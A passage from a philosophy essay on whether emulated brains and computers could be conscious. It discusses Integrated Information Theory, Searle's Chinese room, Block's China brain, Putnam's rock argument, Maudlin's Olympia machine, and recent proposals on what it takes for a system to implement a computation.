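IIT's developers accept the second and third steps. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an earlier statement of the theory, describes two networks that behave alike for at least four time steps, though only the one with loops has a positive φ. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, call loop-free counterparts of this kind zombies, although they differ physically from the originals. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), they attribute the difficulty to the lack of a necessary link between behaviour and the physical process that supposedly produces consciousness.

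*Functional Equivalence*, a talk abstract from World Wide, replies that the match may hold only for fixed relations between input and output. The two networks could still differ in how their activity develops over time and how they respond to damage. That's true, but scientists can already tell the networks apart by looking inside. A difference in how they respond to damage doesn't show which one is conscious without a theory that connects that difference to experience.

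IIT's defenders prefer to reject the first step. Each of us knows from our own case that experience exists, and they think scientists should test a theory in healthy adults, whose reports we have good reason to trust, before extending it to other systems. This is a reasonable way to compare the same brain awake and asleep, since in neither state is it a loop-free network. But Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig replied in 2021 that appeals to first-person experience can't rescue theories like IIT.

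The same problem applies to an emulation run on two kinds of chip. It would make identical claims to be conscious on both, so those claims couldn't be evidence for IIT over computational functionalism, or the reverse. The unfolding argument is therefore better as a warning about evidence than as a reason to think the ordinary processor is conscious.

### A very conscious grid

Another objection is that IIT implies too much consciousness in simple machines. Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* gives the example of a circuit that decodes Reed–Solomon codes, which computers use to correct errors in data. By IIT's measure, a large enough circuit of this kind would be vastly more conscious than a person.

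Tononi replied with a 14-page defence of what he called "the conscious grid". He accepted that a large flat grid of simple logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, could be highly conscious even if it did nothing intelligent. Such a grid is hard to divide without loss. Halving a grid 1,000 gates wide severs about 1,000 links between neighbours, and halving a wider one severs more.

Tononi also advised Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Seeing a blank wall takes little thought, but the wall still looks spread out in space, with each part next to others. Tononi thinks that gridlike areas at the back of the brain produce this experience, so he doesn't find it absurd that an artificial grid might have a similar one.

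This makes the grid less strange, but it doesn't explain why the grid should have more experience than a person who sees the wall and also hears, thinks and remembers. Intuitions about grids could be wrong, but IIT gets much of its support from agreeing with ordinary judgements about consciousness, such as that people are conscious when awake but not in dreamless sleep. Most people are about equally sure that an idle grid isn't more conscious than they are.

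Under the 2026 formula, a deterministic grid would have a φ of zero at the level of single gates. The problem would remain, because slightly unreliable gates could make its φ positive again, as they do for A and B. Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* that, if IIT is right, people could easily design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. An engineer could apparently put a huge grid in the same box as an emulation, and the grid would be the conscious part.

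### Tests on living brains

Marshall and colleagues accept that confidence in what IIT implies about machines should depend on how well the theory does in humans. IIT does explain some puzzling facts. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem essential for experience. According to IIT, this is because it consists of modules with little connection between them. IIT also offers an explanation for why consciousness fades in deep sleep even though the brain stays active, which is that slow waves interrupt the interactions between its parts.

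Doctors can look for this loss of integration by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring the complexity of the electrical response. Marshall and colleagues call the resulting index the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness and credit IIT with predicting what the index would detect. They note that proponents of newer theories now claim to explain the same results.

A more direct test compared IIT with global workspace theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when it is widely available in the brain. Before the experiment, supporters of both theories agreed on predictions with a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, which published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces, objects and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes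 inside the skull.

IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would represent an image and stay synchronised with one another for as long as it was visible. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity involving the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

Both theories had mixed results. Activity in some areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation that IIT's supporters expected. Frontal areas carried some information about the images but not about every feature people saw, and the second burst was mostly missing.

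The missing synchronisation is a reason to trust IIT less, including its implications for computers. But the experiment couldn't show which chips, if any, would make an emulation conscious. The participants all had living brains, and nobody calculated their phi. Even results that clearly favoured global workspace theory would only have shown which brain activity accompanies experience in people, and an emulation would calculate that activity too. If researchers repeated the experiment on a faithful emulation, its simulated cortex should give the same results on both chips.

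## A brain computed by hand

For computational functionalists, it doesn't matter whether an emulation runs on an ordinary processor or a neuromorphic chip, because both do the same calculations. Given enough time, people could also do by hand anything that a digital computer does. Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a person working with pencil, paper and fixed rules. So anyone who accepts the conscious-computation option has to accept that a crowd of people doing calculations could produce an experience that none of them has.

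### Thirty million years for one second

Suppose the emulation uses simple neurons like those in the fly model. Each neuron has a card with a few numbers describing its current state, and a list of its synapses onto other neurons. When a neuron fires, a clerk works down its list. For each synapse, the clerk finds the receiving neuron's card, adds or subtracts the synapse's strength, and writes down the new total.

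A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If each passes on about one signal a second, and a clerk takes ten seconds over each signal, then one second of the person's life requires

10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ seconds

of work, or roughly 30 million years. If eight billion people shared the work equally, they would need 125,000 seconds, which is about a day and a half.

| Time in the person's life | One clerk | Eight billion clerks |
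|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 32,000 years | 2 minutes |
| 1 second | 32 million years | 1.4 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 trillion years | 340 years |

These are round figures for illustration. They cover only signals at synapses and leave out other updates, such as the leak in each neuron's voltage, the changes that come with learning, and the person's simulated body. They also leave out the time clerks would spend looking for cards. At a hundred synapses to a sheet, the lists alone would make a stack of paper 100,000 kilometres high, about a quarter of the way to the Moon. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a network of spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ operations a second. At ten seconds per operation, the whole world's population would need 40 years to compute one second of life.

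Nobody will ever do this, but the conscious-computation option applies however much time and paper the calculation takes. If the emulated person has a toothache during that second, the option implies that this person really feels pain. The clerks don't feel it, and they don't know what the numbers mean. They work from Monday morning until Tuesday evening to produce the pain, but to the emulated person it seems to last one second.

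### Searle's room and his water pipes

Writers imagined minds made of people long before anyone could simulate a fly. The encyclopedia article *Chinese room* mentions a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov in which people in a stadium act as switches and memory cells to translate a Portuguese sentence, though none of them knows the language. In 1974 Lawrence Davis imagined a brain made of telephone lines and offices full of staff.

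The most famous version, in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), has only one clerk. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has everything that a program could give a computer, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

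Searle's rules needn't resemble anything in a brain. In one reply, which he attributes to people at Berkeley and MIT, the program is closer to an emulation because it simulates every firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the questions. If the program understands nothing, it is hard to say what her brain has that the program lacks.

Searle responds by giving the man in the room a set of water pipes. The rules now tell him which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answer comes out. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He says the simulation copies "the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduces the pattern of firing without the causal powers that produce mental states.

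The pipes make his view vivid but do little to support it. His opponents think the pattern of causes among neurons produces mental states, and the example gives them no new reason to change their minds.

### Looking for the pain in the wrong place

Many defenders of machine minds reply to Searle that the clerk is only one part of a system that also includes the cards, the lists and the rules, and that any understanding or pain belongs to the whole system. They compare the clerk to a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head, which doesn't understand Chinese even though the speaker does.

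Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in him does. This doesn't follow, because part of a person can have an ability the person lacks. For example, your immune system distinguishes between viruses that you can't tell apart.

It is also hard to imagine anyone memorising an emulation. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has no room to store the strengths of another 10¹⁴ and still remember its own life. Searle only needs this to be possible in principle, but anyone who could do it would have a brain far larger than ours, and we have little idea what else might go on inside it.

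Still, Searle is right that this reply gives no positive reason to think the system understands anything. It shows only that the clerk's ignorance doesn't prove the system understands nothing.

### A nation with radios

In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) imagines that the government of China agrees to simulate someone's mind for an hour. A billion people receive two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body, while satellites display a letter that everyone can see. Each person carries out one line of a table, rather than acting as a neuron as in many retellings. For example, one person's only task might be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the letter to M. The nation as a whole does what the simulated person would do, but Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether it feels anything.

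A table like this would be hopelessly long, because it needs a separate line for every state the whole mind can be in. Even a hundred million on-off parts have about 10 to the power of 30 million possible combinations. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Block that a mind would need at least that many people. No one can picture a crowd that large, so an intuition about it is very weak evidence.

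Hand calculation avoids this problem because the clerks follow a rule for each neuron and need no list of whole-brain states. They have to keep 86 billion cards, which is a large but comprehensible number.

Block also considers the objection that his nation would be too slow to hold a conversation. He imagines intelligent beings who seem almost motionless to us. When we watch time-lapse films of them, we find them chatting about how they can make sense of us only by slowing down films of us. If such beings could be conscious, slowness alone can't rule out experience, so Block gives up the easiest explanation of why his nation would feel nothing.

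A broader reply is that almost any mind looks unlikely to be conscious when its parts are viewed up close. Leibniz imagined enlarging a brain to the size of a mill and found it hard to see how a mechanism could perceive anything. But someone walking around inside an enlarged human brain would see only membranes and moving ions, even if the brain's owner had a toothache.

Block accepts that grey matter looks no more suitable for experience than a crowd does. He answers that we know the intuition is wrong about brains, because we have brains and have experiences, but we don't know that it is wrong about nations. He adds that the crowd's screams wouldn't be good evidence of pain, because its designers meant it to scream as we do.

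These points are fair, but the intuition is still weak because it fails in the one case where we know the right answer. The points show that we lack evidence of pain in the clerks' calculations, but not that there is none.

### Slow, split and reordered

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), a novel about emulated people called Copies, describes what it might be like to run slowly. Paul Durham wakes up as a Copy whose simulated brain runs 17 times slower than the original. He showers and eats breakfast at what seems to him a normal speed. When the original Durham talks to him, he hears a brief squeak, followed by a replay slowed down enough to understand. An afternoon for a Copy takes half a week for visiting relatives. A brain computed by eight billion clerks would run about 125,000 times slower than a biological one, but it's hard to see why experience should stop at some slowdown between 17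 and 125,000.

The clerks could also lock the cards away for a century and then carry on. The person wouldn't notice, because nothing on the cards would record the gap. Half the clerks could work in Peru and the other half in Poland, exchanging numbers by post.

Changing the order of the work is more difficult. In the novel, Durham runs a Copy by jumping ten seconds ahead and then calculating the states in between backwards. Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a later page of answers to readers, concedes that this would almost certainly be impossible. If x₀ is the state of the brain at the start and F is the rule that produces each next state, then

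x₁ = F(x₀), x₂ = F(x₁), x₃ = F(x₂), …

and there is no known shortcut to a state thousands of steps ahead. An algorithm called Hashlife can sometimes skip steps in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, but Egan doubts that it would help with a human body. He suggests that someone could calculate all the states in a disguised code first and present them in the ordinary code afterwards. But at that stage none of the presented states would produce the next, so the result would be more like a recording.

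The clerks could make a smaller change of order while they are still calculating. If every signal between the left and right halves of the brain takes at least five milliseconds to arrive, nothing that happens in the right half can affect the left half during the next five milliseconds. A clerk could therefore work through that period for the whole left half before starting on the right. A single clerk would spend about 80,000 years on the left half, and for most of that time the cards for the two halves would describe different moments.

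Egan agrees with readers who say that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines its final state regardless of how the calculation is done. The person's memories and reports will be the same whatever schedule the clerks follow. Functionalists can take this as a reason to think the schedule makes no difference to experience. But, as with the patient whose neurons surgeons replaced, we can't tell from the reports whether the schedule matters.

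A commenter in the LessWrong thread *getting over dust theory* objects that nobody could interact with a mind whose states were scattered or in reverse order. Conversation would be impossible, since the clerks would need your question before they could work out the answer. But people who are dreaming can't hold a conversation either, and they have experiences.

### When does it hurt, and how many times?

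It's tempting to ask whether the pain would be in the numbers, the calculating or the result. The conscious-computation option says that *running* a computation is enough, and running one is a physical process. Clerks move pencils, and if one clerk had written a different number, others would have written different numbers too. Completed sheets in a warehouse don't run anything, so the option doesn't imply that they feel pain. (Whether a rock might also run a computation is a separate problem.)

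This answer still leaves the timing of the experience unclear. If you look around a room while your tooth aches, the pain and both sides of the room seem present together, but the corresponding entries on the cards might be made tens of thousands of years apart.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out two conditions from earlier work by Bennett. Under "Chord", everything that makes up a moment of experience must be present at one instant. Under "Arpeggio", the ingredients can be spread over a period. The clerks could satisfy something like Arpeggio, though the period might have to be hours or millennia long. Chord is harder for them to satisfy. If they finish each millisecond before starting the next, there is an instant when all the cards describe the same moment, but the numbers are then only written on paper. If the left half gets ahead of the right,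 there may be no such instant.

Real brains might also fail a strict version of Chord, because their signals take several milliseconds to travel from one region to another. But the chemistry of neurons sets a brain's pace, while the clerks' pace depends on things outside the calculation, such as the length of their breaks.

Defenders of the option could add a requirement about timing. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which classifies 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) think this would violate the letter of computational functionalism but arguably not its spirit. Algorithms are usually defined only by the sequence of their states. A requirement that many things happen at once would exclude a single clerk, but eight billion clerks working in step could meet it. To exclude them too, the requirement would have to specify a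 minimum speed, and nothing in the idea of computation determines what that speed should be.

Counting the experiences may be an even bigger problem. Suppose that, to catch mistakes, two clerks do every sum on separate sets of cards and compare their results. This looks like one calculation that the clerks check. If they stop comparing, it looks like two calculations, and perhaps two toothaches. But if neither clerk ever makes a mistake, the numbers on both sets of cards are the same whether or not the clerks compare them. Campero and colleagues list a related group of "slicing problems", in which the possibility of running a computation in different materials conflicts with the unity of experience.

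It also isn't clear what counts as part of the process. The clerks do the arithmetic in their own brains, which are also controlling their posture and thinking about other things. IIT's rule for overlapping sets would presumably pick out each clerk's brain, and the crowd as a whole would feel nothing. Computational functionalism has no such rule built in.

A similar puzzle about counting could arise for biological theories. If surgeons could split every neuron lengthwise into two working halves and slowly move the halves apart, one person might become two without any obvious moment when it happened. Nobody can do that to a brain, but engineers often run the same calculation twice for safety.

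### Is the clerks' toothache a refutation?

Block doesn't think an absurd conclusion is enough to refute a theory. He would reject such a theory if there were also no independent reason to believe the conclusion, no way to explain away the absurdity, and no good reason to believe the theory.

The hand calculation doesn't clearly meet these conditions. The idea that it would produce experience seems absurd partly because it is hard to see a mind in an enlarged brain. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement, which he extends to a single person with written records, is an independent reason to accept that idea. If the argument is convincing, we should expect the clerks' sums to produce experience. Rejecting it removes one of the main reasons to believe that a computation can be conscious.

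Another response is to accept that a computer could be conscious but deny that the same computation done on paper would be. The blog post *China brain* attributes to Piccinini the view that mental states depend on the particular kind of mechanism that carries out their functions in the brain. A nation exchanging radio messages might not contain that kind of mechanism. This view avoids Block's example but gives up the claim that computation alone is enough for consciousness. It may also rule out consciousness in ordinary processors, which fetch and update stored numbers much as the clerks do.

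The other two options avoid the conclusion that the clerks' calculation produces a toothache, but each has a different problem. The uncomputable-neuron option relies on a physical process that nobody has found. The unconscious-emulation option implies what most people would probably say about the clerks, that nobody feels a toothache. It is much harder to accept in a case like that of Chalmers's Joe, who would be sincerely mistaken about his own experience.

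The conscious-computation option doesn't imply any mistake like that, because on this view the emulated person is right when they say their tooth hurts. It does mean accepting that there can be pain in a very unfamiliar place, which goes against intuitions we formed by living among people and animals. Those intuitions deserve some weight, but the trouble with counting and timing is a better reason for doubt. If running the right computation is enough for an experience, there ought to be some way to tell whether two clerks with identical cards have produced one toothache or two.

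## The rock, the recording and the lookup table

We can count the toothaches that two clerks produce only if there is a fact about whether the clerks are running the computation. A computation is abstract, while cards, processors and rocks are physical, and philosophers call the relation between the two "implementation". In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this relation is far too easy to satisfy, because every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules.

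### How a rock could run a program

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, explains the argument with a machine that Turing once described. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second, cycling through positions A, B and C. If someone applies a brake, the wheel stays where it is.

Now watch a rock for the same six seconds. Light and gravity from its surroundings constantly disturb it, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. Call its successive states r₁ to r₆ and give each one a label:

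| Second | Wheel | Rock | Label for the rock's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | r₁ | A |
| 2 | B | r₂ | B |
| 3 | C | r₃ | C |
| 4 | A | r₄ | A |
| 5 | B | r₅ | B |
| 6 | C | r₆ | C |

The rock counts as being in state A when it is in r₁ or r₄. Under these labels, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the wheel. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) doubts that anyone can rule out such contrived-looking labels by drawing an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

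The same method works for an emulation. If one second of the emulated person's life takes a thousand steps, we can list a thousand successive states of the rock and label each with the matching state of the emulation.

In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop asks what follows if a robot has experiences purely because of the program it runs. Once the robot's inputs are fixed, the program goes through one definite sequence of states, and any object's states can be labelled to match that sequence. So if the robot has experiences, everything does. Bishop calls these hidden minds "pixies". Since the labels can be chosen freely, a rock would have your toothache, along with every other experience that a program could produce in the same number of steps. Bishop takes this to refute the view that running a program is enough for experience.

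### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that an object implements a machine only if it would also have done the right thing in situations that didn't arise. The wheel's full set of rules is:

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake off | B | C | A |
| Brake on | A | B | C |

If touching the rock counts as applying the brake, a rock touched at second 2 should have stayed in B. Instead it would have gone into r₃, which is labelled C, or into a new state with no label. Even the top row could fail, because a passing cloud could have sent the rock into a state that isn't on the list. The labels fit only one run of the machine, not how it would behave under other conditions.

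Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument by supposing that the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes through its states reliably whatever happens outside, and the dial is a part with many settings that stays wherever someone puts it. The dial's spare settings can stand for states that don't come up on the actual run. He proves that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. He accepts this result but says such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state can lead to only one other.

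Adding inputs makes the requirement harder to meet, but still not hard enough. One machine could print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of all its inputs, every possible history of inputs leaves it in a different state. Someone can then label those states to match the second machine's, so by the rules so far the first machine is also testing for primes.

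Chalmers therefore also requires each value in the program's state to belong to its own region of the physical object, and the regions to affect one another as the program's rules specify. The state is a list of these separate values, as in the description of functional organisation that he used for the fading qualia argument.

For example, take two switches that copy each other at every step, and let the left and right halves of a rock stand for them. At second 1 we label the left half's state "on" and the right half's "off", and at second 2 we label their new states the other way round. The rock then matches the switches. But suppose the left half had been in its second-1 state while the right half was in its second-2 state. Both halves would then count as "on", and two switches that are both on should stay on. Nothing in the rock would make its halves stay in states labelled "on". An emulation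 has billions of parts, whose states can combine in a vast number of ways, and only something organised much like the emulation could respond correctly to every combination.

A system can still pass the test through labelling alone if every part keeps a record of what every other part has done, because no two histories then look alike. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Within eight steps, an imitation of 86 billion neurons would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers thinks even this imaginary system shouldn't count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each of the program's rules, but leaves the details open.

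The requirement about regions may also be too strict. An ordinary computer moves data around, so the numbers for one simulated neuron might be in different places at different times. Chalmers suggests that a looser rule could allow for this, but nobody can apply his test to an emulation on an ordinary processor without first specifying that rule.

### Playing back a recording

Suppose engineers save every number in the emulation at every step while the emulated person has a toothache, and later play the file back. The computer's memory goes through the same states in the same order. If a sequence of states were enough for experience, the playback would produce the experience of pain again.

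The playback fails Chalmers's test for running the program. If one neuron's number were changed halfway through the emulation, the change would affect the neurons it connects to, then the neurons they connect to. In the playback, the next stored number would replace the changed one and everything would go on as before. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the same states as he does but wouldn't be a cognitive system.

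A story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff does the same thing to a living brain. Scientists cut the connections between its neurons and give each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have. Every neuron still fires on schedule, so the scientists feel free to scatter the neurons across the universe. Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that this case needn't worry someone who thinks experience is computation. Each neuron now fires at its set time whatever the others do, so the neurons no longer run the brain's program.

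### A table of every reply

The "giant lookup table" that Block discussed in 1981 is harder to exclude, because it responds to what people say to it. For every possible history of inputs, the table lists what the emulated person would do next. A 30-key keyboard allows 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible histories of 1,000 keystrokes. Nobody could build such a table, but in principle it would describe a toothache to a dentist and change the subject if the dentist did.

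Unlike the recording, the table gives the right outputs even for inputs that never occurred. Chalmers admits that if a program were only a set of inputs, outputs and undivided states, the table might count as running it, and he finds this troubling. His requirement about parts excludes the table. In the emulation, billions of simulated neurons affect one another before the person answers, while looking up an entry in a table involves nothing that corresponds to those neurons.

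That seems the right result. The conscious-computation option also gives a more sensible account of when any experience would occur. If someone filled in the table by running the emulation through every possible conversation, the option implies that there would be an enormous number of experiences while they did so, and none when someone later looked up a reply.

### Maudlin's machine

Chalmers's test depends on what an object would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin asks how that could matter to a pain that someone is feeling now. He has no idea how pulses of water could produce a toothache, but he says electrical pulses in neurons are just as mysterious, so his argument doesn't rely on the intuition that strange materials can't feel pain.

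His target is the combination of three claims:

- *Sufficiency.* Anything that runs a certain program on a certain input has a particular experience, such as a toothache, while it does so.
- *Necessity.* Nothing has the experience unless it is carrying out some non-trivial computation.
- *Supervenience.* What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time, so an object that does nothing to the system can't make a difference.

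Maudlin designs a machine to show that these claims can't all be true, though each is plausible to someone who thinks experience is computation. He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer that runs the toothache program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.

1. Run Klara once and note which trough it uses at each step. Rearrange the troughs in that order. If Klara uses a trough twice, put another one at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they hold the same value.
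2. Replace Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara did. The arm pays no attention to what is in them.
3. Put a float in each trough. Beside it, put a complete copy of Klara, set to the step that Klara had reached at that trough and held still by a block of wood between its gears. Attach the float to the block with a slack chain.
4. If the water level in a trough differs from the original run when the arm arrives, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops.

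Maudlin calls the complete machine Olympia. The arm alone carries out no interesting computation, since it does the same thing whatever the troughs contain, so the necessity claim implies that it has no toothache. With the copies attached, the machine would respond correctly to any contents. It therefore runs the program, and the sufficiency claim implies that it has a toothache. But on the original input, the floats, chains and copies all stay still, and the arm does exactly what it did alone. The supervenience claim then implies that the copies can't make any difference to what the machine experiences.

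Small changes make the problem more vivid. Suppose a sliver of metal hangs between the gears of every copy, touching nothing. The gears would jam if a chain ever pulled out a block, so Olympia no longer runs the program. The toothache would have to stop because of pieces of metal that never touched anything. Or suppose the chains, which nobody ever pulls, rust. The pain would have to disappear at the moment they became too weak to move the blocks.

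Someone might reply that a machine that would have acted differently in other circumstances is already doing something different now. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. Removing a few pins that the ball never goes near doesn't change its path or the reasons for it, although it would change where the ball went after a different launch.

He also applies the argument to a brain. Suppose two complete recordings of its activity show the same neurons firing in the same pattern, but between the recordings someone cut a synapse that played no part in the activity either time. The brain would now respond differently to some inputs, so it might no longer run the same program. Anyone who ties experience to the program would have to allow that the brain was conscious during the first recording and not the second.

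Chalmers's answer to Putnam therefore raises a problem. If unused parts matter, a toothache can depend on things that do nothing. If they don't matter, there is as much reason to attribute a toothache to Olympia's arm as to the whole machine, and it becomes hard to explain why a recording has none. Chalmers notes the problem in a footnote and says it needs a full treatment of its own.

For the ever-growing system, he suggested requiring a uniform mechanism. That requirement might exclude Olympia, because an arm handles the expected input and copies of Klara handle everything else. It wouldn't help with the cut synapse, since a brain uses the same kind of mechanism throughout.

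### Deleting what the program doesn't use

Bishop makes the same objection by removing unused parts of a program. A robot with a detailed program looks at a red square and reports that it is red. Engineers then delete, one at a time, every branch of the program that this run doesn't use. The robot still goes through the same states and gives the same report. By the end, its program is a single fixed sequence, which a simple counter could match. If the experience of red faded during this process, it was because engineers removed instructions that the robot wasn't following.

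All the deleted branches together did nothing during the run, so it doesn't help to say that small losses add up, as with removing grains of sand from a heap.

According to Bishop, Chalmers objects that the last robot "merely acts like a clockwork toy", whereas gradual replacement with chips keeps a person sensitive to their surroundings. Bishop responds by imagining a fault in the original robot's camera that leaves a picture of a red square in its memory whatever is in front of it. The robot is no longer sensitive to what is there, yet presumably its experience is the same. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the rest of the program would still respond if someone changed the picture in memory. The stripped-down robot lacks this kind of inner sensitivity, which even a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed keeps.

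Bishop also moves too quickly from the stripped-down robot to the rock. The robot's remaining parts still act on one another, and a number in one register helps produce the number in the next, but the halves of the rock never acted on each other in this way.

This difference suggests a way out, which is to say that experience depends on the causes actually at work among a system's parts. Several of Maudlin's critics defend computation along similar lines. Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), argues that Olympia doesn't compute, because in a real computation the input is an active cause of what happens, whereas Olympia's arm would move the same way whatever the troughs contained. Klein (2008) argues that a computation depends only on changes in the material that carries it out, so a system can run a program for some inputs without having the equipment for all of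 them. On that view, cutting an unused synapse doesn't disrupt the computation. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, similarly argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations.

I think this is the most promising reply, but it changes the conscious-computation option. Klara and Olympia would go through the same program states on any input. If only Klara has a toothache, the program, in the usual sense, doesn't cause it. Maudlin would welcome that conclusion. He allows that a silicon brain, or even one made of water pipes, might be conscious, provided that its parts affect one another as neurons do. It is less clear whether an emulation on a single processor meets that condition, because the same circuit updates every neuron's number.

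The reply also has trouble with neurons that stay silent. A neuron often fires partly because another neuron, which could have inhibited it, doesn't fire. If the silent neuron is part of the cause, Olympia's motionless floats may be too, since the arm carries on only because they don't move. If it isn't, the reply leaves out much of what brains do.

### A test that looks inside the machine

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to state exactly what a machine must share with a brain. They reject labels that an observer chooses, and count several physical states as one computational state only if the grouping reflects how the system itself behaves when disturbed. They then compare two systems by what would happen inside each, and what each would output, after every possible intervention.

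Their example has two parts, x and y, which can each be 0 or 1, and an input u:

new x = y

new y = x ⊕ u

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or (1 if exactly one value is 1), and the output is x. Suppose both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 0. The table compares an undisturbed run with one in which someone sets y to 0 at step 1:

| Step | Input u | x, y undisturbed | x, y after the change |
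|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

A computer with one register for x and another for y responds to the change in the same way, so it passes. A lookup table can store the right output for every series of inputs, but it fails because it contains no y to change. A recording fails because it doesn't respond to different inputs. A network without loops also fails, because it needs a new component for y at every step, so holding y at 0 means changing many components instead of one.

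Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument against IIT doesn't affect their proposal. The networks with and without loops do differ on their test, but both make the same reports, so the argument's point about evidence still applies.

The proposal does allow some emulations to be conscious. If experience depends on this inner organisation, and an emulation has the same organisation as a brain, it has the same experience. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They don't claim to show that experience depends on this organisation, or that an ordinary computer running an emulation would have the same organisation as a brain. Since no machine will match a noisy brain exactly, they add a version for close matches. It assumes that a small difference in organisation can make only a small difference in experience, which is false if experience can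 vanish suddenly.

They reply to Maudlin that an unrealised possibility counts only if the part responsible for it is active in producing the present state. The computer reads and rewrites the register for y at every step, so they count what would happen if someone changed y. They mistakenly describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, when the arm is active and the copies of Klara are idle. With that corrected, their reply succeeds against Olympia. The copies don't count, so Olympia lacks the program's organisation, and the slivers of metal make no difference.

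Unused synapses are a harder case. An emulation might consult a neuron's list of synapses only when that neuron fires. If the neuron is silent for a whole second, the rule about idle parts excludes the list for that second. But the proposal also appears to need the list, because without it the emulation couldn't respond as the brain would if an intervention made the neuron fire.

Kanai and Ma could say that the organisation includes only the parts that are working at a given moment. That would answer Maudlin, but it would also weaken the test, because two systems could then count as having the same experience even if they would respond differently to an intervention that nobody makes.

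### Which program is it running?

Kanai and Ma want the states to be the system's own because otherwise the program is only somebody's description. In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean argues that computation is always part of our description of a physical system, not part of the system itself. But whether a brain is in pain is a fact about the brain itself, so he concludes that being in pain can't be the same thing as running a program. He calls the arbitrariness of these descriptions the most pressing problem for computational functionalism, and his confidence in the theory has fallen from about 80% to about 30%.

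The argument confuses choosing which program to talk about with determining whether an object implements it. Chalmers agrees that almost everything implements several programs at once, and that people choose which one to talk about. But that choice doesn't affect whether an object implements a given program, just as a surveyor's choice to map a hill's height or its rainfall doesn't affect how high the hill is. If conditions like Chalmers's exclude the rock, McLean needs a further reason to think that no object objectively implements a program.

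McLean is partly right, because Chalmers's conditions are vague. They require the right transitions in "all (or perhaps most)" situations, and nothing determines how many situations are enough. But McLean also assumes that consciousness isn't vague in this way, and someone who accepts borderline cases of consciousness can reject that assumption.

A bigger difficulty is that a single emulation implements several programs at once. One describes ion channels, another describes whole neurons, and perhaps others describe groups of neurons. The emulation objectively implements all of them, so something has to settle which one determines what the person feels. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two independent AI programs could have two minds, but it is much less plausible that one head contains a separate mind for each level of detail.

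According to IIT, a system is conscious at the level with the highest φ. Kanai and Ma have no such rule and allow that a system might be conscious at more than one level. They require the chosen level to be causally closed, but McLean thinks no level of the brain above its chemistry is. If he is right, the list of candidate programs is much shorter, but a faithful emulation may be intractable.

The same difficulty arises with the two clerks who each do every sum on their own cards. Kanai and Ma hold that two physically distinct systems with the right organisation produce two instances of the conscious process, which suggests two toothaches. But the clerks and their cards also make up one larger system, which carries out the calculation with every part duplicated. If that system meets the conditions too, there might be a third toothache, and we can't tell from the definition of implementation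 alone whether to count it.
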